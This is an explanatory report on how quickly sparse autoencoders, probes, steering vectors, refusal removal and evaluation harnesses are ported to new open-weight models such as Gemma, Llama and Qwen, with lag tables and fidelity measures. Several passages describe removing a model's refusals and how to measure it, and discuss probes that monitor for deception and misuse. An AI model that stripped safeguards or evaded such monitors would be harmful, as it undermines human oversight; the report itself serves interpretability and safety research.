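# How quickly safety and interpretability techniques reach new open-weight models

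## What has to be rebuilt when a new open-weight model is released?

An open-weight language model, such as those in the well-known Llama (Meta), Qwen (Alibaba), Gemma (Google) and DeepSeek families, is a text-generating AI system whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter. Researchers have developed techniques for examining the internals of such models, changing their behaviour, monitoring them for misuse and testing what they can do. They usually develop each technique on one or two models. When a developer releases a new model, somebody has to rebuild the technique for it, or at least check that the old version still works. A technique rebuilt or adapted in this way is called a port. Some ports are available within days of a release, others take months, and some techniques are never ported.

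### Weights, layers and activations

A model's parameters, or weights, are the numbers that training adjusts; an "8B" model has about eight billion of them. In *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*, Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026) call a model open-weight when its developer provides the complete weights, the tokenizer (which splits text into the word fragments, or tokens, that the model processes), a full account of the architecture and enough code to run the model on any input. Open source is a stricter standard. Llama, for example, has a restrictive licence and is released without its training code, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. The weights are usually enough to port a safety or interpretability technique to a new model.

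A downloaded copy of an open-weight model also stays fixed, whereas the company behind a closed model can change it at any time. Outsiders can use a closed model only through a website or a paid interface, and they never see its internal computations. Michaelov and colleagues conclude that they cannot do mechanistic interpretability, the study of those computations, on a closed model at all. According to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), a developer can open a closed model later but cannot close an open one. Researchers who are late to port a technique to an open model can therefore still get the model, but when a developer adds a safeguard late, copies without it are already in circulation.

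Text enters the model as tokens and passes through a stack of layers. Each layer outputs a long list of numbers for every token, called its activations, which the next layer takes as input. Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope* (2024) gives the usual account of what activations represent. Early layers might represent a fact, such as Michael Jordan playing basketball, and later ones something more abstract, such as whether a text is factual. Each list combines a small number of these concepts, called "features", out of possibly millions.

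Models differ in how many layers they have and how many numbers they use to represent each token at each layer. *How Far Can You Steer?* (Raj, 2026) compares four models, including Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers with 4,096 numbers per token, and Qwen2.5 7B, which has 28 layers with 3,584. A tool made of 4,096 numbers cannot run on that Qwen model. Mistakes are harder to notice when the sizes match. Llama 2 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B all have 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per token, so software will apply one model's tool to another without an error message. But each model was trained separately, and nothing makes the thousandth number in one correspond to the thousandth number in another, so the output may be meaningless even if it looks like a result.

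Developers often publish two versions of the same model. The base model is trained on raw text and continues whatever text it receives. The instruction-tuned model is the base model after further training, which makes it follow instructions and refuse some requests. The two therefore have the same number and size of layers, and their activations may still be similar. A tool made for the base model has a decent chance of working on the instruction-tuned one, but it has to be tested there.

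### Five kinds of tool

A steering vector is a direction that software adds to a model's activations to change its behaviour. To make one, a researcher collects $N$ pairs of examples, one of each pair showing the behaviour and the other its opposite. The researcher runs them through the model, records the activations $h^+$ and $h^-$ at a chosen layer, and averages the differences:

$$v = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(h_i^+ - h_i^-\right), \qquad x' = x + \alpha v$$

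The second formula describes the intervention, in which the software replaces each activation $x$ with $x'$, where $\alpha$ sets the strength and its sign sets the direction. Raj used the same text on all four models, including 900 pairs for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and 275 for refusal, but extracted new vectors for each. Each model also needed a new search for the best layer and strength. Only the pairs and the code can be reused on a new model.

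A probe is a small classifier that reads a property, such as deception or a user's harmful intent, from a model's activations. The simplest kind learns a weight for each number in the activation, adds up the weighted numbers, and raises an alarm if the total is above a threshold. Because the model has already computed the activations, this takes far less compute than having a second language model read the conversation, which is why Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, developed probes for Google's own closed model. The labelled training text can be reused for a new model, even when another model wrote it. Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, trained a probe for Beam, an open-weight model from their company Reflection AI, partly on conversations that other models had produced.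 They ran the text through Beam and trained the probe on Beam's activations. The resulting probe fits only Beam, and porting it to another model would require new weights and a new threshold.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a trained dictionary that rewrites activations as a few active features out of many thousands. It works in two steps, which Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *DLM-Scope*, write in the standard form:

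$$h = \text{ReLU}(W_E x + b_E), \qquad \hat{x} = W_D h + b_D$$

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) turns an activation $x$ into a much longer list $h$ in which most entries are zero (ReLU sets negative numbers to zero), then tries to rebuild $x$ from $h$. Training penalises both the squared error between $x$ and the reconstruction $\hat{x}$ and the total size of the entries in $h$. The features aren't specified in advance, so after training someone has to read the texts on which each feature fires and work out what it stands for. The trained SAE and these interpretations are specific to one model and usually to one layer of it. Google DeepMind trained more than 400 SAEs, with over 30 million features, to cover two sizes of Gemma 2. Only the training code and the text corpus can be reused for the next model, and of the five tools, the SAE generally takes the most resources to remake.

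Reusing existing SAEs can reduce this work. Wang and colleagues tested SAEs from base models on instruction-tuned versions and found the features largely stable, though they mainly studied diffusion language models, which fill in masked text over several passes instead of writing from left to right. In *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) transferred SAE weights between models of different sizes. They fitted an affine map, a matrix multiplication plus a constant shift, from one model's activations to the other's and used it to convert the weights. This shortens the rebuilding, but somebody still has to fit a map for every new pair of models.

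Refusal removal alters a model's weights so that the model stops declining harmful requests. The result is a complete model that runs in any software that ran the original. The altered weights can't be transferred to a different model, so people have to repeat the work for each release, but they can test the result with the same requests.

Unlike the other tools in this section, the evaluation harness does not have to be rebuilt for each new model. It is software that runs a fixed set of tests on any model and scores the answers. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models*, describe the best-known one, EleutherAI's, as a way to run any benchmark on any model. *CLARIN-PT-LDB* (2026), which describes a Portuguese leaderboard built on this harness, explains that a task file specifies the benchmark, a template that turns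 each entry into a prompt, and the rule for extracting an answer from the output. None of these has to refer to a particular model. The UK AI Security Institute's *Inspect* similarly provides one interface to many models. Once a harness can load a new model, it can therefore run hundreds of existing tests on it. The infrastructure around the harness takes more work. In *Releasing AISI's Engineering Playbook*, the institute lists what else large evaluations need, including somewhere to run untrusted code and the computing power to host the models.

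### Measuring the delay

The availability lag is the time from the publication of a model's weights to the first public port of a given technique to that model. Counting from the announcement could include days when no outsider could have started a port. Reflection AI announced Beam on 5 October 2026, but the weights became available only on 16 October, according to Turing Post. A port published on 26 October would have a lag of ten days, although 21 days would have passed since the announcement.

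The method lag is the time between a technique's publication and its first public use on an open-weight model. It is zero when the inventors demonstrate the technique on an open-weight model, as academics usually do. The lag matters for techniques that a company first develops on a closed model, such as the probes for Gemini, because outsiders have to rebuild them from a written description.

The last delay is the adoption lag, the time from a model's release to its regular use in published research. Measuring it requires counting model names in papers, which is harder than it sounds. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (2026) identifies the names before classifying each as open-weight or proprietary, so that assumptions about openness cannot influence which names it picks up. It does not automatically count a vague mention of a model family that contains both kinds. Any threshold for "regular"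 use is also somewhat arbitrary. Still, the lag is real, since one of the four models in Raj's November 2026 study is Llama 2, from 2023.

"First public port" can mean the first upload or the first release that other people can rely on. The first upload is often just a file labeled with the model's name. A reliable release documents the layer, training text and settings used, includes measurements on data that its maker did not train on, and can be loaded and run by a stranger. It may come weeks after the first upload, and sometimes it never comes. Using the upload date for one technique and the reliable release date for another creates a false difference in speed. It is sound practice to record both dates and to call a port unchecked when nobody has published a measurement.

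Leaving out models that have no port makes the average lag look too short. Suppose that a technique reached three models after 5, 10 and 30 days, and that a fourth model still has no port 300 days after its release. Dropping the fourth model gives an average lag of 15 days. Keeping it gives an average of at least 86 days, which rises until someone makes the port. Dropping unported models therefore understates the lag most for the techniques that most often fail to arrive. The fourth model should be recorded as "not yet ported", with the date of the last search. Statisticians call its lag censored, because the exact value is unknown but must be at least 300 days. The median is a better summary than the mean here, since it is 20 days whether or not the fourth model is ever ported.

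Averaging the lag over completed ports also makes the latest releases look fast, even if porting has not sped up. A model released 20 days ago can only contribute a lag of 20 days or less. One remedy is to measure the share of models that had a port within, say, 90 days of release, counting only models that are at least 90 days old.

### Does the port work?

Fidelity is how closely a port matches the performance the technique had where it was first shown to work. Each kind of tool needs its own measure of fidelity.

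For an SAE the usual measure is variance explained. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, use its complement, the fraction of variance unexplained; subtracting that from one gives

$$\text{variance explained} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|x-\hat{x}\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|x-\bar{x}\|^2}$$

where $\bar{x}$ is the mean activation and $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over many tokens. A perfect reconstruction scores 1. Guessing the mean every time scores 0. There is no lower limit.

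A toy example shows how the same sparse autoencoder (SAE) can score both above and below zero. The example has four tokens, and each activation is a single number instead of several thousand. The SAE is trained on model A, whose activations lie between 2 and 8, and then run unchanged on model B, whose activations are higher.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Activations | 2, 4, 6, 8 | 10, 11, 13, 14 |
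| SAE's reconstructions | 3, 4, 6, 7 | 8, 8, 9, 9 |
| Sum of squared errors | 1 + 0 + 0 + 1 = 2 | 4 + 9 + 16 + 25 = 54 |
| Mean activation | 5 | 12 |
| Sum of squared distances from the mean | 9 + 1 + 1 + 9 = 20 | 4 + 1 + 1 + 4 = 10 |
| Variance explained | 1 − 2/20 = 0.9 | 1 − 54/10 = −4.4 |

On model B, the SAE does far worse than always answering 12. Its reconstructions rise in the right order, but they are far from the true values, which makes the squared error large. Real dictionaries have failed in the same way.

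Wang and colleagues also report "explained variance", but they divide by the average squared size of the activations instead of their spread around the mean. For model B, the squared activations sum to 100 + 121 + 169 + 196 = 586, so the same very poor reconstruction now scores 1 − 54/586, or about 0.91. Scores calculated in these two ways are not comparable, even when both are called "explained variance".

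A high score can be misleading even with the right denominator. In many models, a few very large activation values put nearly all the variance along a single direction, so an SAE that reconstructs that direction well scores highly even if it reconstructs the rest poorly. Delisle and Tan found that SAEs for Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction unexplained, so the overall score understated the error on the rest by a factor of about 890.

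A second measure is how well the model predicts the next token when the reconstructions replace its activations. *Aligned Training* (2026) defines recovered cross-entropy as $(H^* - H_0)/(H_{orig} - H_0)$, where $H$ is the model's prediction error. $H_{orig}$ is the error when the model runs normally, $H^*$ is the error with the reconstructions in place, and $H_0$ is the error with the activations set to zero. If those errors were 2.0, 2.5 and 12.0, the score would be 0.95, even though an increase from 2.0 to 2.5 is substantial damage. The score is high because zeroing a layer damages the model so badly that almost any reconstruction looks good by comparison.

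Neither measure shows that the features mean anything. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compared fully trained SAEs with versions whose feature directions stayed close to their random starting values. In one comparison, the fully trained version explained 0.81 of the variance and the restricted one 0.70. On a test of how well single features pick out known concepts, they scored 0.77 and 0.75. A port needs a good reconstruction score, but that score does not show that it is useful for interpretation.

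Probes must be tested on new data. The measure is often AUROC, the chance that the probe gives a randomly chosen positive example a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect). Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, trained a deception probe for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on role-playing scenarios and tested it on three other datasets. It scored 0.874, 0.706 and 0.606. Probes trained directly on those datasets scored between 0.869 and 0.950, so the activations did contain the information, and the first probe had learned something narrower. Since scores can drop this much within one model, anyone who ports a probe and gets a poor score has to run the old and new probes on the same unfamiliar text to tell whether the new model or the new data caused it.

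Evaluating steering requires measuring both the change in behaviour and the loss of quality, because strong enough steering will change any behaviour but also ruin the model. Raj set a limit on lost accuracy in three general tests, chose the strongest steering that stayed within it, froze the settings and tested again on fresh questions. Only 37.5% of the chosen settings held up on both behaviour and ability when the limit was one percentage point, and 72.7% did when it was three. *AxBench* (2025) has a language model grade each steered answer from 0 to 2 for the target concept, for following the instruction and for fluency. Without the fluency grade, strings of on-topic fragments would score well. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) gives the combined score as the harmonic mean of the three grades, so grades of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, and a zero on any of them makes the whole score zero. *Does Steering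 Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) used a broader set of 15 measures and found that the intended effect and the side effects generally grew together as the steering got stronger.

Testing a model whose refusals someone has removed also takes two measurements. The first is how often it still refuses a fixed set of harmful requests. The second is how much ability it retains, measured by comparing its scores on ordinary tests of knowledge, mathematics and language with the original's. Without the second measurement, a low refusal rate is easy to misread, because a model so damaged that it produces only gibberish also refuses nothing. The suite by Yang and colleagues is a fair template, since it scores refusal and jailbreak behaviour alongside general ability and compares each with the unaltered model on the same prompts.

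Evaluations are the hardest part to rebuild. A harness can score a new model on the first day, but the score depends on elicitation, which is the evaluator's effort to bring out what the model can do through prompts, tools and settings. Biderman and colleagues ran one set of school science questions in two common prompt styles. The first scores each answer as a continuation of the question, and the second lists the options by letter. Mistral-7B rose from 50.1% in the first style to 72.4% in the second, while Falcon-7B fell from 40.2% to 25.9%, about what guessing would give on a test with four options. No single style is therefore fair to both models, and a prompt tuned on last year's model may understate what this year's can do. Because the upper limit of a model's ability is unknown, a score shows only the least it can do, and how closely that reflects its full ability depends on how hard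 the evaluators tried to elicit it.

### Who makes the ports

Four groups can do the rebuilding. The first is the model's developer. Google DeepMind trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) for Gemma 2, and Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing SAEs and steering models with them, lists a set that Alibaba made for its Qwen models. The second group is other companies and government institutes. Goodfire, an interpretability company, trained an SAE for Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, and the UK AI Security Institute publicly released Inspect, its evaluation framework, in May 2024. The third is academic or grant-funded researchers, such as the Fudan University team behind the Llama Scope SAEs. The fourth is volunteers, who work in their own time with computing power they pay for or borrow.

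People often use "volunteer" or "the community" to cover both the third and fourth groups. Several SAEs on Neuronpedia, including ones for Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5, are listed under one person's name with no institution, so the listing doesn't show who paid for the time or the machines. Kutsyk, who studied whether SAEs carry over from base models to fine-tuned ones, describes himself as a master's student and a scholar at MATS, a mentoring programme for AI safety research. Yoo and Skapars worked at two universities and got their computing power from another such programme, AI Safety Camp. A former Apple engineer started Neuronpedia alone, and its backers now include Open Philanthropy, the Long Term Future Fund and Anthropic. Some projects mix the groups. Allaire's *Announcing Inspect Evals* presents a collection of "community contributed" tests that a government institute assembled with two outside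 organisations.

Who pays to port a technique to a new model affects what anyone could do if the port is slow. If grants pay for the work, funders can speed it up by spending more, but it stops when they lose interest. Unpaid work depends on which models hobbyists like and can fit on their own hardware. Where no record shows who paid, the label should be "unknown".

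## How soon do sparse dictionaries appear, and who trains them?

Someone outside the developer has usually published a sparse autoencoder (SAE) for a well-known new model within about three months of its release. For the main releases of 2026, it took about six weeks or less. These first SAEs often cover a single layer. Complete sets, with an SAE for every layer, have mostly come from the model's own developer, between zero days and a year after release. The very largest models may never get a public SAE.

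### The sets of 2024 and early 2025

Google DeepMind (2024) announced Gemma Scope on 31 July 2024, the same day Google released Gemma 2 2B and 34 days after it released Gemma 2 9B. Only a developer can release sparse dictionaries on the same day as the model, because nobody else has the weights before then.

Meta released Llama 3.1 8B on 23 July 2024 without SAEs. *Llama Scope* (He, Shu and colleagues, 2024) provided a complete set for the base model on 27 October, 96 days later. The set contains 256 dictionaries, two sizes for each of four places in each of the 32 layers. The team hoped that sharing it would spare other researchers from training their own. *Llama Scope* calculates "explained variance" with the same lenient formula as Wang and colleagues, so its scores aren't directly comparable with most others. An EleutherAI SAE for the same model may have come first. It is undated, but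 Neuronpedia lists it below Llama Scope, and the list runs roughly from newest to oldest.

Goodfire trained SAEs on bigger models but covered fewer layers. Meta released Llama 3.3 70B on 6 December 2024, and Goodfire's *Mapping the Latent Space of Llama 3.3 70B* announced an SAE for it before the end of the year. At first people could use the SAE only through Goodfire's paid interface. The weights became downloadable on 10 January 2025, 35 days after the model's release, according to *Announcing Open-Source SAEs for Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B*. The SAE covers layer 50 of the model's 80. Goodfire had removed about 3.5% of the features from the hosted version, some because they never fired and some because they could produce harmful text. By February 2026 the company had retired the interface, so anyone who had built on it had to move to the downloadable weights.

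Goodfire also trained the first SAEs for DeepSeek R1, a 671-billion-parameter model released on 20 January 2025. In *Under the Hood of a Reasoning Model*, Goodfire acknowledges that most independent researchers can't easily run a model of that size, so it published databases of the texts on which each feature fires most strongly. Researchers can read these without running R1, but can't use them to see which features fire on a new text.

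### From days to a year

OpenAI released its small open-weight model gpt-oss-20b on 5 August 2025. On Hugging Face, the main site for sharing model files, Goodfire lists an SAE for layer 15 of the model that was last changed on 8 August. That would be a lag of three days, although the list doesn't show when Goodfire made the file public. The SAE's name includes "Hackathon", which suggests that it was built quickly for an event.

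The better-known SAEs for this model are by the researcher Andy Arditi. Neuronpedia's *GPT-OSS-20B* page dates them to September 2025, 27 to 56 days after the model's release. Neuronpedia added browsable pages and automatic descriptions of the features in November, as it announced in *Llama 3.3 70B, Temporal Feature Analysis, Featured Research, gpt-oss-20b*. The same newsletter announced support for Goodfire's Llama 3.3 SAE, whose weights came out in January. People who needed Neuronpedia to run the model for them therefore waited ten months longer to use that SAE than people with a large machine.

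Google released Gemma 3 on 12 March 2025. Its suite of SAEs for the model, Gemma Scope 2, followed about nine months later, in December, according to Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* page (2025). The technical paper, also titled *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025), is dated 16 September, so the work may have been well advanced by then.

Outsiders had already released SAEs for one size of Gemma 3. *A bunch of Matryoshka SAEs*, which Neuronpedia credits to David Chanin, covers every layer of Gemma 3 1B. The makers had computing power left over from MATS, a mentoring programme, and didn't want to waste it. They warn that they hadn't tuned the settings very hard. Leftover computing power isn't a source of SAEs that anybody can plan around. Neuronpedia lists this release below the gpt-oss SAEs, so it probably came out before September 2025, months ahead of Google's suite.

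Alibaba took longer still with Qwen3. It released the model on 28 April 2025, and Alibaba Cloud announced the Qwen-Scope suite of SAEs close to a year later, in April 2026. The suite also covers Qwen3.5, which was first released on 15 February 2026 according to *A Dream of Spring for Open-Weight LLMs* (Raschka, 2026), so the lag for that model was at most 74 days. Alibaba seems to have trained SAEs for whichever models it had when it decided to build the suite.

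An individual still trained the first sparse autoencoder (SAE) for Qwen3.5. *Qwen3.5-4B TopK SAE · Layer 18*, itself a one-layer SAE, credits an earlier one from March 2026 to a maker called kroonen-ai. Kroonen-ai's *Mapping the Mind of Qwen 3.5 9B* describes training an SAE for a single layer in about four hours on one consumer graphics card.

Google released Gemma 4 on 2 April 2026, and this time outsiders trained all the SAEs. Kruger's *60 Layers of Interpretability* released SAEs for every layer of the 31B model, which were online by 4 May. Viv Shaw's *gemma-loupe* (2026), which covers every layer of the small E2B model, was online by 16 May. Also in May, Neuronpedia's *Gemma-4-E4B* page credited SAEs for another small model to Decode Research, an organisation that supports Neuronpedia. In June, the *Gemma-4-31B* and *Gemma-4-E2B* pages credited their SAEs to David Chanin personally.

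The table gives the shortest and longest possible lag when only the month of release is known. "At most" means the SAE was online by the date shown and may have appeared earlier.

| Model and release | SAE and date | Lag in days | Maker | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, 31 July 2024 | Gemma Scope, 31 July 2024 | 0 | Google DeepMind, the developer | Every layer |
| Gemma 2 9B, 27 June 2024 | Gemma Scope, 31 July 2024 | 34 | Google DeepMind, the developer | Every layer |
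| Llama 3.1 8B, 23 July 2024 | Llama Scope, 27 October 2024 | 96 | He and colleagues, academics | Every layer, base model |
| Llama 3.3 70B, 6 December 2024 | Weights, 10 January 2025 | 35 | Goodfire, a company | Layer 50 |
| Gemma 3, 12 March 2025 | Gemma Scope 2, December 2025 | 264–294 | Google DeepMind, the developer | Every layer, five sizes, base and instruction-tuned |
| Qwen3, 28 April 2025 | Qwen-Scope, April 2026 | 338–367 | Alibaba Cloud, the developer | Every layer, three base models |
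| gpt-oss-20b, 5 August 2025 | Hackathon SAE, 8 August 2025 | About 3 | Goodfire, a company | Layer 15 |
| gpt-oss-20b, 5 August 2025 | BatchTopK SAEs, September 2025 | 27–56 | Andy Arditi, an individual | Layer 11 and possibly others |
| Qwen3.5, 15 February 2026 | One-layer SAE, March 2026 | 14–44 | kroonen-ai, an individual | Layer 16 of the 9B size |
| Qwen3.5, 15 February 2026 | Qwen-Scope, April 2026 | 45–74 | Alibaba Cloud, the developer | Every layer, four models |
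| Gemma 4 31B, 2 April 2026 | SAE dataset, by 4 May 2026 | At most 32 | Kruger, a small company | All 60 layers |
| Gemma 4 E2B, 2 April 2026 | gemma-loupe, by 16 May 2026 | At most 44 | Shaw, an individual | All 35 text layers |
| Gemma 4 E4B, 2 April 2026 | Gemma 4 SAEs, May 2026 | 29–59 | Decode Research | Layers 7, 21 and 35 |

These rows don't show that porting has become faster. They include only models for which someone made an SAE, and the lag seems to depend more on who took an interest than on the year.

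No Google suite for Gemma 4 had appeared by mid-October 2026, 195 days after the model's release. Google DeepMind's page still presented the Gemma 3 suite as its newest in late July, and in October Neuronpedia listed only Chanin's SAEs for Gemma 4. Since the Gemma 3 suite took about nine months, the correct entry for a Google suite is "not yet ported", with a lag of at least 195 days.

### Coverage

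Gemma Scope 2 is by far the largest of these sets. Gemma 3 comes in five sizes with 188 layers between them, and each size has a base and an instruction-tuned version. Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* describes SAEs at three places in every layer, with four variants at each place, for a total of about 4,500 SAEs. The set also includes transcoders, which predict what a part of a layer will compute instead of reconstructing existing activations, and dictionaries that read several layers at once. Researchers use both to trace how one feature causes another, which a single-layer SAE can't show.

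*Qwen-Scope* is smaller but still complete. For it, Deng, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained two sets of SAEs for each of seven models, six of which are base models. The sets cover 272 layers, for a total of 544 SAEs.

Small groups often cover only a few layers, as Goodfire, kroonen-ai and Decode Research did. One layer near the middle is often enough for steering a model or looking for a particular concept, and Google DeepMind points users with these aims to a subset of layers. Following a computation through the model requires dictionaries for every layer.

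Kruger and Shaw break the pattern, since each covered a whole Gemma 4 model soon after its release, but their sets lack checking. Kruger's SAEs contain 43,008 features for each of 60 layers, or about 2.6 million in total, and his dataset describes 3,000 of them. Two language models wrote the descriptions, and only 35.8% held up when he tested them on new text. Shaw trained on a billion tokens of English web text, twice as many as Alibaba reports for Qwen-Scope, and published the texts that activate each feature most strongly. Neither release announcement reports variance explained, so users can't tell from them how well the SAEs reconstruct the model's activations. Training an SAE for every layer no longer takes a large laboratory, but working out which results to trust is still slow.

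Instruction-tuned versions also often lack sparse dictionaries, although they are the ones most people use. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a suite that covers the instruction-tuned Qwen3 1.7B, 4B and 8B. The suite came out in June 2026, about 14 months after the models.

SAE coverage of the largest open-weight models is thin or missing. *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works* puts Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 at 2.8 trillion parameters and the largest DeepSeek model at 1.6 trillion. Neuronpedia's October list has no SAE for either. It includes a smaller DeepSeek model, V4-Flash, but no SAE release under that name. The list also omits Kruger's and Shaw's sets, so other unlisted SAEs may exist.

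The nearest known case is Kimi K2 Thinking, a model with a trillion parameters. Goodfire's *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale*, published in February 2026, reports an SAE for one layer of the model, trained on three billion tokens. Goodfire used it to steer the model while it was reasoning through a problem. But the article doesn't announce a release of the SAE's weights, and Goodfire's public list contains no SAE for any Kimi model. Training an SAE at this scale is therefore possible, but outsiders don't have the result, so the model still has no port under the definition used here.

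### A case where the old dictionary failed

Decode Research trained its Gemma 4 E4B SAEs on the base model. A researcher might reasonably use them on the instruction-tuned version, because the software raises no error. Andrew Tawfeek (2026), in *SAEs for google/gemma-4-E4B-it (layers 7 / 21 / 35)*, tested this on ordinary text and found that variance explained was about −1008 at layer 7, −268 at layer 21 and −69 at layer 35.

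A score of −1008 means that the squared error was about 1,009 times the variance of the activations. On chat conversations the three scores were slightly better, but still very poor, at about −942, −196 and −59. The SAEs failed because the later training had changed the model's activations too much for them to reconstruct. The unfamiliar format of a chat can't be the main cause, because the SAEs did even worse on the kind of text they were trained on.

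Tawfeek repaired the SAEs by continuing to train them on the instruction-tuned model's activations, half from ordinary text and half from chats. He made three passes over about 8.4 million tokens, or 25 million in all, which is about 2.5% of the billion Decode Research had used to train the SAEs originally. He then tested them on text he had kept out of the training data.

| Layer | Before, ordinary text | Before, chats | After, ordinary text | After, chats |
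|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | −1008.4 | −941.8 | 0.833 | 0.867 |
| 21 | −268.1 | −195.9 | 0.823 | 0.822 |
| 35 | −69.0 | −59.1 | 0.815 | 0.845 |

Partway through the repair at layer 21, Tawfeek's software restarted 7,343 features that had stopped firing and gave them such large starting values that they crowded out the working ones. Variance explained dropped from about 0.82 to 0.73 and recovered only to 0.78, below the 0.8 minimum he had set for release. He switched to smaller restarts and gave the layer an extra round of training. Even so, 15,080 of its 65,536 features never fired in the final test.

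He also found that an earlier test had overstated how well the original SAEs performed on the base model. That test gave scores of 0.87 to 0.89, but it used only seven short, clean texts of about 50 tokens each. On about 262,000 tokens from longer passages, the same SAEs scored 0.19, 0.75 and 0.79. Nearly all of the difference came from 0.1% of the tokens, which accounted for 88% of the squared error at layer 7 and for 59% and 56% at the other two layers. Without those tokens, the scores rose to about 0.90 at every layer.

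Seven texts of 50 tokens contain only 350 tokens, so a fault that affects one token in a thousand probably won't appear in them. The usual precaution of excluding tokens with unusually large activations doesn't help, because the affected tokens' activations weren't unusually large. The 0.90 score describes the layer 7 SAE fairly well for browsing typical features, but 0.19 is more accurate for a monitor that has to read every token.

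The rare tokens don't explain the failure on the instruction-tuned model. There the scores stayed just as negative whichever tokens Tawfeek left out.

This is one person's report on one model, with one training run per layer. Tawfeek hadn't yet measured how much the reconstructions harm the model's predictions or described the features. Other base-model SAEs may not fail this badly, since Wang and colleagues found features largely stable between base and instruction-tuned models in their tests.

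The repair fits with what Google did. McDougall and colleagues started the SAEs for their instruction-tuned models from the base-model ones and trained them further on conversations. They cite earlier DeepMind work showing that most features carry over from the base model to the tuned one. So the dictionary may be largely reusable even though the raw reconstruction is useless until somebody adjusts it, which takes little compute. Anyone who applies Qwen-Scope's base-model SAEs to a chat version of Qwen should first measure variance explained on long texts.

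### Are they worth training?

The team that made both Gemma Scope suites says in its announcement of Gemma Scope 2 that it has "deprioritized fundamental research on tools like SAEs", though it still hopes that others will find them useful. Its reasons go back to March 2025, when, according to Longterm Wiki, DeepMind reported that SAEs did worse than simple probes on practical tasks. McDougall and colleagues add that a good suite costs a lot compared with probes or steering vectors. Goodfire grants that SAEs have known limits and don't solve interpretability, but calls them a central part of today's toolbox.

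Alibaba is much more enthusiastic about SAEs than Google and presents them as tools for building better models. The two positions don't directly contradict each other, because a company can stop trying to improve SAEs and still find uses for the ones it has. The important disagreement is over whether an SAE does any particular job better than a method that takes less compute. Deng and colleagues demonstrate four kinds of use, but only some of their experiments help answer that question.

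The first is steering. When Qwen3 slipped into Chinese while answering an English prompt, a "Chinese" feature was strongly active, and suppressing it removed the Chinese. Amplifying another feature changed a modern Chinese story to a classical style. These are two chosen examples, with no success rate given.

Another use is to identify redundant tests of a model. Deng and colleagues recorded which features each test question activates and used the overlap between questions to predict how much a test could be shortened and still rank models in the same order. Across 17 tests, the predictions had a rank correlation of about 0.85 with the redundancy measured by running 26 model checkpoints. The features also suggest when one test covers another. About 63% of the features that GSM8K (school mathematics problems) activates also appear for MATH (competition problems), but only 10% of those for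 MATH appear for GSM8K. Deng and colleagues conclude that a test suite containing MATH can safely drop GSM8K, but this seems premature because 37% of GSM8K's features don't appear for MATH. Still, a correlation of 0.85 would be useful to a developer who wants to reduce testing, because computing the features requires one model instead of 26.

The data experiments include a detector that flags a text as toxic if any of a few chosen features fires. In English, it reached an F1 score above 0.90 on both Qwen3 1.7B and 8B. F1 combines how many toxic texts the detector catches with how many of its alarms are correct, and 1 is perfect. With a tenth of the labelled examples, the detector kept about 99% of its performance. Features chosen in English also worked fairly well in Russian and French, but much less well in Arabic, Chinese and Amharic. But Deng and colleagues didn't compare the detector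 with a probe trained on the same examples. SAEs had lost that comparison in DeepMind's tests, so it's unclear whether an SAE is needed to build a working detector.

The team also used SAEs to create safety training data. It looked for safety-related features that no existing example activated, had a language model write examples meant to activate them, and kept the ones that did. Training Qwen3-8B on 4,000 real examples and 4,000 of these synthetic ones gave a safety accuracy of 77.75%, compared with 71.75% for 8,000 real examples and 72% for 4,000 real and 4,000 untargeted synthetic examples. It took 120,000 real examples to reach 78.75%, which is presumably the basis for Alibaba Cloud's claim of a roughly 15-fold gain in efficiency.

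The accuracy figure, however, averages two kinds of error, and only one improved. Compared with the 8,000 real examples, the targeted examples cut wrongful refusals of harmless requests from 34.5% to 20.5%, which is a useful gain, but the share of harmful requests that succeeded rose slightly, from 22% to 24%.

Alibaba's best evidence comes from training, where it compared its methods with alternatives. One experiment penalised a language's features during fine-tuning to reduce unwanted switches into that language. In Qwen3 1.7B, this cut unwanted Chinese from 0.81% of answers to 0.22%, compared with 0.53% for the next-best method. It also eliminated unwanted Korean in the test. In the 8B model, it had almost no advantage, cutting unwanted Chinese from 0.96% to 0.66%, compared with 0.70% for the next-best methods. Changes in general test scores ranged from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of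 2.4 on the 8B model.

The other training experiment dealt with answers that repeat themselves forever. This fault is so rare that it hardly ever comes up in ordinary reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers and penalises bad ones. The team couldn't just penalise the repetition features, because they also fire when a model repeats something for a good reason, such as quoting the user's question. Instead, it used them to produce the fault on purpose, adding one repetitive answer to each group of answers that the model learned from. Endless repetition fell much further than with ordinary reinforcement learning in all three models tested. The effects on other abilities were mixed. The 30B model gained 5.8 points on a multilingual mathematics test, compared with 1.1 with ordinary reinforcement learning, while the 8B model lost 2.1 points on following instructions, compared with a loss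 of 0.6 with ordinary reinforcement learning. The team had first tried to steer the model towards good answers, but gave up because steering could not make it reason correctly and sometimes made its writing worse.

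## Do steering vectors and probes carry over to new models?

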